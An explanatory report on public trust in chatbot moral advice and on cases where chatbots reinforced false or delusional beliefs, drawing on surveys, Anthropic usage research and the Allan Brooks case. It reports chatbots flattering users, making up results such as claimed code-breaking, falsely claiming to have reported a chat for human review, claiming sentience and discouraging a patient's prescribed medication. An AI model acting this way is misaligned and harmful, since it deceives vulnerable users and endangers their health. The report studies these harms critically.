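In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers told participants which conversation was misleading, but an ordinary user who gets conflicting answers from two assistants has to decide that for herself. Researchers could test how well people do this by giving them a misleading conversation and an accurate one in random order, without saying which is which, and asking them again a month later what they believe.

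## Surveys and usage records: trust in assistants and reliance on their judgement

In experiments on moral advice, researchers make sure everybody reads the advice, but in everyday life an assistant can influence people's moral judgements only if they consult it and take some notice of the answer. Surveys estimate how many people consult assistants and how far they trust them. Companies' records of conversations are evidence of how far users let assistants make judgements for them.

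### How many people ask for advice

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49 per cent used chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Pew asked these users whether they ever used chatbots for each purpose on a list.

| Purpose, in Pew's words | Chatbot users | All adults |
|---|---|---|
| "To search for information" | 86% | 42% |
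| "To get medical advice" | 42% | 20% |
| "To get news" | 27% | 13% |
| "For emotional support or advice" | 20% | 10% |
| "For companionship" | 8% | 4% |

The list did not include moral guidance, and the closest item, "emotional support or advice", does not match it well. Someone like Maria, who asks whether to report a colleague, might answer no because she wasn't looking for emotional support. Someone who sought comfort after a bereavement might answer yes without having asked a moral question. The share of adults who ask chatbots for moral guidance could therefore be well above or below 10 per cent. The item also doesn't distinguish people who sought support or advice once from those who seek it every night.

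Younger people are more likely to seek emotional support from chatbots. One in five adults under 30 say they get such support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). In a separate Pew study, 12 per cent of American teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16 per cent for casual conversation, as Silberling reports in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026).

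All these figures depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Pew's panel may also differ from the public. The response rate was about 3 per cent, allowing for everyone who declined to join the panel, dropped out or did not answer. Pew weights the answers to match the population, but weighting cannot correct for every difference between panel members and other people.

Many Americans are wary of chatbots. In the February survey, 45 per cent of non-users said distrust of chatbots' accuracy was a major reason they did not use them. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 39 per cent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June said chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19 per cent said the opposite. The June figures cover all adults, including people who have never tried a chatbot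 for this purpose.

### Rating moral advice without knowing its source

People judge an assistant's moral reasoning much more favourably when they read it without knowing where it came from. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, adapted Alan Turing's test, which a computer passes if judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. They had 286 American adults read ten pairs of short passages about why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair. The other came from a class of 68 university students, whose best answers the researchers had picked.

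Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's as more intelligent, fair and trustworthy, among other qualities, but not more compassionate. This preference was consistent across people, but the margins were modest. Over the ten pairs, the median participant chose GPT-4's passage as more intelligent in three more pairs than the student's (for example, six to three, with one tie), and as more trustworthy in one more.

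The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. About 80 per cent of participants were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed this part of the test. Participants may have recognised its answers because they were too well written, or because of their word choice and slightly greater length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to style.

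Danica Dillion and others compared GPT-4o's advice with that of someone harder to outdo than students, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which explained part of the difference.

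Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, brought GPT-4's style closer to Appiah's by showing it one of his replies as an example. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after GPT-4's release. Online participants, business students and a panel of 17 academics and clergy rated GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful. When they had to choose between the two, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. The academics and clergy chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were too few of them to distinguish this from an even split.

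In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that someone reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah has thought about for a long time. His objection is a good reason not to conclude from the ratings that GPT-4o's advice was morally better. But most people who ask an assistant for advice probably read the answer quickly too, so the ratings are still useful evidence of how acceptable they would find the advice.

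### What changes when people know the source

Aharoni and colleagues also asked participants how willing they would be to consider asking an AI for moral advice. The average answer was 2.38 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), although the same people had just preferred GPT-4's reasoning. The researchers did not ask how willing participants would be to take moral advice from a student, so some of this reluctance may have nothing to do with AI.

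Meincke and colleagues tested the effect of knowing the source in an experiment with 642 people, each of whom considered five of the dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What they chose between | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Receiving advice from a human expert or an AI | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | Which advice was more useful | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | Which advice was more useful | 53.7% |

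Meincke and colleagues conclude that people became less averse to AI after seeing the quality of its advice. They acknowledge that the rise from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent is weak evidence for this, because the question also changed. A person can prefer to consult a human expert and still find the AI's answer to a particular letter more useful.

The fall from 53.7 to 46.8 per cent when the sources were named is better evidence, because those two groups read the same advice and answered the same question. However, people also learned from the labels that an expert had written the other answer. The paper's estimates imply that naming the sources raised the expert's average usefulness rating by about 0.24 points on a seven-point scale and lowered the AI's by about 0.15, though the drop was not statistically significant. Respect for the expert may therefore explain at least as much of the effect as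 distrust of the AI.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found clearer signs of distrust. In the first of four studies, 1,008 people in Britain read about dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group of people in hiding. Participants then read a recommendation with a one-sentence justification, attributed to a human adviser for some and an AI adviser for others. They trusted the AI less than a human who gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on the AI for other issues and would blame someone more for following its advice.

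In dilemmas like that of the baby, where harming one person is the means of saving others, participants also had less trust in advisers who gave the utilitarian advice to harm one person for the greater good. This was partly because they disagreed with the advice, but a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' own opinions. Human advisers also lost trust when they gave utilitarian advice. In the second study, after the same adjustment, they lost more than AI advisers did, perhaps because participants already expected an AI to be utilitarian. A utilitarian AI adviser is therefore at a disadvantage both because it is an AI and because of the advice it gives.

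Participants were also less likely to expect to agree with an AI in the future than with a human, even when they agreed with the advice they had read. Myers and Everett suggest that people see good advice as more of a fluke when it comes from an AI.

This helps explain why someone can rate an assistant's advice highly and still distrust the assistant. She can rate the advice just by judging the words in front of her, and a fluent, well-organised answer makes a good impression. But to decide whether to trust the assistant, she has to predict how good its other answers will be, including on questions she cannot judge for herself. One good answer is little evidence of that, as Goldman's emphasis on track records implies. She may also think moral advice should come from someone who knows what it is like to suffer. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral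 advisors* notes that people may be reluctant to entrust moral decisions to an AI if they believe it cannot fully think and feel.

However, Landes and colleagues' experiment with absurd answers showed that people's stated distrust of chatbots is a poor guide to how much chatbots influence them. People who say in surveys that they distrust chatbots may still change their minds after reading a chatbot's advice.

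### Handing over judgement to Claude

A company can look at what its users ask for instead of relying on their memories, but it still has to decide what counts as personal advice. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gives the example of a conversation about a difficult situation at work, which might cover how to get on with a colleague, how to advance in a career and whether the user is burnt out. The share of conversations a company reports as personal advice therefore depends on how it classifies mixed ones like this.

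The most detailed records of people relying on an assistant's judgement are in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

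Suppose Maria asks Claude about a colleague's expense claim. If Claude assures her, without evidence, that he has been stealing for years, it may distort her beliefs. If she lets Claude decide whether loyalty should matter, she delegates a value judgement. If Claude writes an accusation and she sends it without considering whether she agrees, she delegates an action. Researchers who see only the conversation cannot know what Maria values or whether her colleague is a thief, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for such disempowerment.

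The researchers used AI models to classify the conversations, so nobody had to read users' private exchanges. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. For value judgements, a conversation was mild if the user occasionally asked for Claude's opinion on a question of values. It was moderate if the user regularly treated Claude as the judge of right and wrong, for instance by asking whether they were a good person. It was severe if the user systematically handed over their moral judgement to Claude, for instance by saying that they trusted only its ethical guidance.

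The rates are rough estimates. The researchers compared the model's ratings with human ratings of a separate set of conversations, and more than 95 per cent were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every conversation as "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The initial filter also missed slightly more than 10 per cent of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe.

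### How often it happened

*Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, gives the rates for severe cases.

| Category | What counted as severe | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements handed over | The user systematically relied on Claude's moral judgement | About 1 in 2,100 |
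| Actions handed over | The user left many decisions to Claude in different areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common. Sharma and colleagues grouped together 7,883 moderate or severe conversations to study what happened when users handed over value judgements. If these all came from the main sample, they made up about 1 in 190 conversations.

The rates also varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe in at least one category, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Software accounted for about 40 per cent of all conversations, which lowers the overall rate. An assistant used mainly for personal matters might have a much higher rate.

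When users left value judgements to Claude, they nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and they rarely disputed the answer. The verdicts were most often about people in the users' lives. In some conversations about romantic relationships, Claude had heard only one side of the story but called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without encouraging users to think about what they wanted from a relationship.

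These conversations could have pushed users towards harsher judgements, but researchers cannot tell from the transcripts whether they did. A woman who asks whether her partner is manipulative may have already decided to leave him and want reassurance. Her partner may also be manipulative, in which case Claude's verdict would be accurate. To measure Claude's influence, researchers would need to know what she thought beforehand and what she would have thought without the conversation.

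Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had acted on false beliefs or regretted following Claude's advice. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018 per cent. For example, some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, then told Claude that the messages did not sound like their own words. In the main sample, the researchers found no clear sign that anyone had adopted a moral judgement that conflicted with their own values. They point out that this is weak evidence that it never happened, because they could detect it only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation.

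### Users' ratings and the trend over time

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 of them to study changes between late 2024 and late 2025.

In all three categories, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they did not realise the beliefs were false. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values. This is partly a result of the method, since the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs.

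Training assistants directly on such ratings might encourage users to hand over more of their judgement. To see whether current training has this effect, Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 invented conversations in which users invited Claude to make judgements for them. Claude produced 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest did not substantially change the share that took over the user's judgement. This kind of training may therefore not create the problem, but it does not seem to correct it.

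The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The increase followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. A shift towards personal topics does not fully explain it either, because the share also rose within the topics where such conversations were most common.

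The increase may partly reflect a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 500 complaints about simple errors and 20 conversations that show potential for disempowerment. If a better model stops making those errors, users might rate only 500 conversations, with 20 still showing that potential. The share would double from 2 to 4 per cent although nobody had become more dependent. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, and also suggest that more vulnerable people may have begun to give ratings or that users may have become more comfortable talking about personal problems, but the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

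### Rare conversations and large numbers

A rate that sounds negligible can still mean a large number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues take the example of a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. If it had the same rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs as Claude, 0.076 per cent, the daily number would be

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000.

Nearly 28 million conversations a year would be severe in this respect, though they would make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total. The calculation assumes that Claude's rate applies to another company's assistant, which may have different users and respond to them differently.

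It also counts conversations, not people. If severe conversations were spread at random, someone who had one conversation a day would have about a 24 per cent chance of at least one severe conversation in a year. But they are probably concentrated among fewer people, since Sharma and colleagues found them more often when users were in crisis or strongly attached to Claude. The same yearly total could mean one severe conversation each for 28 million people or 100 each for 280,000. The researchers cannot tell which is closer, because they did not track users across conversations.

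## Case reports of unfounded beliefs built up with a chatbot

Case reports can show how a belief develops because they follow one person for weeks. Usage records seldom do, though they can show how common a type of conversation is. One of the best documented cases is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who came to believe in May 2025 that he and ChatGPT had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He gave his transcript to The New York Times, whose investigation appears in full in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

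### How the belief grew

Brooks was 47 and had no history of mental illness. After watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number and said that science seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thinks ChatGPT began to shift from straightforward answers to flattery at this point.

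Brooks then suggested that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT called the idea revolutionary, named it "chronoarithmics" and proposed uses for it in logistics, astronomy and code-breaking. When Brooks asked for proof, it ran what it described as simulations and reported that the theory had broken the encryption that protects payments around the world.

If this had been true, banks and governments would have been in danger. At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks wrote to security experts and to agencies including the US National Security Agency. His moral principles did not have to change for him to do this, because a false factual belief can change what someone thinks they ought to do. Many people would feel obliged to report such a danger.

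Almost nobody replied. ChatGPT attributed the silence to the seriousness of the findings and told Brooks that a security agency was probably watching him. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), his brother thought Brooks was having delusions of grandeur, and ChatGPT answered that not everyone was ready to see what Brooks had seen. Under these explanations, neither silence nor criticism counted as evidence against the theory.

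Brooks spent about 300 hours in the conversation over three weeks. He wrote about 90,000 words and received more than a million from the chatbot. He skipped meals and slept badly, and his work suffered.

### Why he could not check the mathematics

Brooks had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. If it would have reassured him whether or not the theory was sound, its answers were no evidence for the theory. His friends were enthusiastic, but they were reacting to his accounts and screenshots of the same conversation, so their enthusiasm added little independent evidence.

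He had some reason to trust ChatGPT, because he had used it for years for recipes and everyday advice, and he told the newspaper that he "always felt like it was right". But as with the track records Goldman discusses, good answers about recipes are weak evidence that it is reliable on cryptography.

Brooks had not finished high school and could not follow the code that ChatGPT wrote for him. The mathematician Terence Tao, who reviewed the material for the newspaper, said it mixed the technical and informal meanings of terms. ChatGPT had at first written real programs to attack the encryption, but when these made little progress, it reported successes that had not happened. Tao added that chatbots' long, structured answers can look rigorous when they are not.

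A cryptographer could have tested the main claim by sending Brooks an encrypted message and asking him to read it. According to Milton, one expert sent Brooks puzzles but then stopped replying. Brooks could not run such a test alone because he depended on ChatGPT to do the decoding and to tell him whether it had worked.

### How a second chatbot helped

Milton reports that Brooks first asked Google's Gemini leading questions, and it replied that he would be a modern-day Einstein if the theory were viable. On 24 May, he was troubled that none of the researchers he had contacted had answered, so he consulted Gemini again and described the work more neutrally, as a hypothetical case. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he passed each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT conceded that the discovery was false.

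The New York Times gave excerpts from the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 and asked them to continue it. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started, so Gemini was not simply a more sceptical system. The newspaper concludes that Gemini recognised the problem because Brooks presented the whole scenario at once in a new conversation. His first attempt suggests that neutral wording mattered too, but two consultations are too few to separate these explanations.

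At the end, ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review, a claim he could not check. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the transcript, that ChatGPT could not do this. Adler also applied OpenAI's own safety tools to one conversation of more than 200 messages. They classed 86 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91 per cent as flattering Brooks for being unique. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the system responds to people in distress.

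### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Two weeks before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described as "overly flattering or agreeable". The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

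This is the company's own early assessment, but it shows how a flattering assistant can pass tests that rely partly on users' approval. The withdrawn update does not explain Brooks's case, because he began his conversation on 6 May, after OpenAI had restored an earlier version.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns across 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots. These people, or in some cases their relatives, described the experience as psychologically harmful. Many of the 19 came from a support group, and the researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusional thinking. Nine of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, and nine involved discussions of whether AI is sentient.

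The researchers drew up 28 codes for things that users or chatbots might write, such as a chatbot's claim to have feelings. They then used a language model to decide whether each code applied to each message, with the three previous messages as context. In a check of 560 messages, the model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time, so the percentages below are approximate.

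| What the message did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarised what the user had said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot implied or claimed that it was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

One chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Moore and colleagues report some form of sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages, but elsewhere in the paper they put the figure at more than 80 per cent. Both figures count summaries of what the user said as sycophancy, though a chatbot might also summarise a sensible idea. The study has no comparison group of ordinary users, so it cannot show how unusual any of this was.

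Conversations continued for more than 50 per cent longer after a message in which the chatbot presented itself as sentient than after other messages. Claims of sentience may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to prompt such claims.

### Whether the chatbot only echoed the user

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used a similar set of logs from 19 people to test whether chatbots influence users' delusions or merely repeat them. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and its influence fades with every turn. The model fitted the logs significantly better when chatbots could influence users than when only users could influence chatbots.

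Users had a stronger immediate influence on chatbots than chatbots had on users, but the users' influence faded faster. After about two turns, the chatbots' influence was the larger of the two, though only about a seventh of it was left. The largest influence overall was the lasting effect of chatbots' earlier messages on their own later ones, which fits the idea that starting a new conversation helped Brooks.

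The analysis shows that chatbots' messages helped predict users' later messages, but it does not show that they caused users to write them. If a man grows more agitated during a sleepless night, the chatbot may elaborate on his first strange remark just before he makes a stranger one that he would have made anyway. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors like this could mislead them, and say that an experiment to settle the question would be unethical.

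Researchers can safely test how other models would have replied. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave models 589 excerpts from such conversations and counted replies that showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. The original replies did so 86 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for GPT-5.4, a newer model. But the researchers had chosen excerpts in which the original replies were bad, so any model was likely to do somewhat better. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored only 50 per cent when they ran it again, so it is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with that figure. Progress was also uneven, and one version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70 per cent. Adding 100 earlier messages to the excerpts raised the rate by about 4 percentage points.

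### Psychiatric case reports

Psychiatrists can add medical histories that chat logs lack. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him, but later encouraged the belief. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant. She recovered with treatment, but the delusion returned three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, resumed the stimulant and slept little while travelling. She relapsed even though she was by then using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

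*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking several drugs. ChatGPT gave him some cautious advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also affirmed his belief in a spiritual awakening and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. He at first refused the antipsychotic, and said the chatbot's advice had influenced that decision. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Even if the chatbot did not make him ill, it may have interfered with his treatment.

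In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old who already believed that online media contained coded messages for him. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment.

### Cause, amplifier or subject matter

These cases have three main interpretations. The chatbot may cause a delusion that the person would not otherwise have had, amplify an illness that is already present or developing, or only supply the subject matter for a delusion that would have arisen anyway. In support of the last interpretation, *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in earlier decades believed that radio or television was sending them messages. It adds that chatbots differ in being fluent and responsive, which may make their output seem more personal or authoritative.

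Of these cases, Brooks's is the strongest evidence that the chatbot was a cause. He had no history of mental illness, the theory took shape during the conversation, and he abandoned it once another source contradicted it. But the psychiatrist Nina Vasan, who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagrees about the cannabis, which he had used for decades without psychological problems. His therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional. Psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that do not yield to contrary evidence, and Brooks gave up his belief the day he received a clear contradiction, so he may have been badly misled rather than ill.

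Amplification explains the psychiatric cases better, because each patient was already ill or had another likely cause. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that users' vulnerabilities interact with chatbots' sycophancy and false statements. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues show that even a user who reasons perfectly can spiral into unfounded beliefs.

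A possible mechanism and a sequence of events are not enough to establish the cause, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis, and notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. Companies could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen users a promising safeguard first, such as interrupting very long conversations earlier. If those users then developed delusions at a lower rate than other users, that would be good evidence that long conversations had contributed.

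### How many users show signs of psychosis or mania

Case reports cannot show how common these experiences are, because people and doctors choose which cases to report. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of weekly users, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, so 0.07 per cent would be about 560,000 people a week.

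The estimate is uncertain because the signs are so rare. If 0.02 per cent of users really showed them and the detection software wrongly flagged another 0.05 per cent, the total would be 0.07 per cent, but five out of seven flagged users would be false positives. OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces some false positives and says its figures may change substantially as its methods improve.

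The estimate also does not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Any popular product will have some users with psychosis or mania, and the estimate counts them whether the chatbot made them worse, helped them or had no effect. The rates in Claude's usage records describe what happened in conversations, not users' mental health, so they cannot show how many people a chatbot harmed either.

### The states' lawsuits

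On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and they want courts to order product changes, penalties and damages. Brooks had filed his own suit in November 2025. The claims in all these suits are allegations, not court findings.

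According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and would add more with the help of experts. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. Protections for children would not have applied to Brooks or to the patients in the psychiatric reports, who were all adults.
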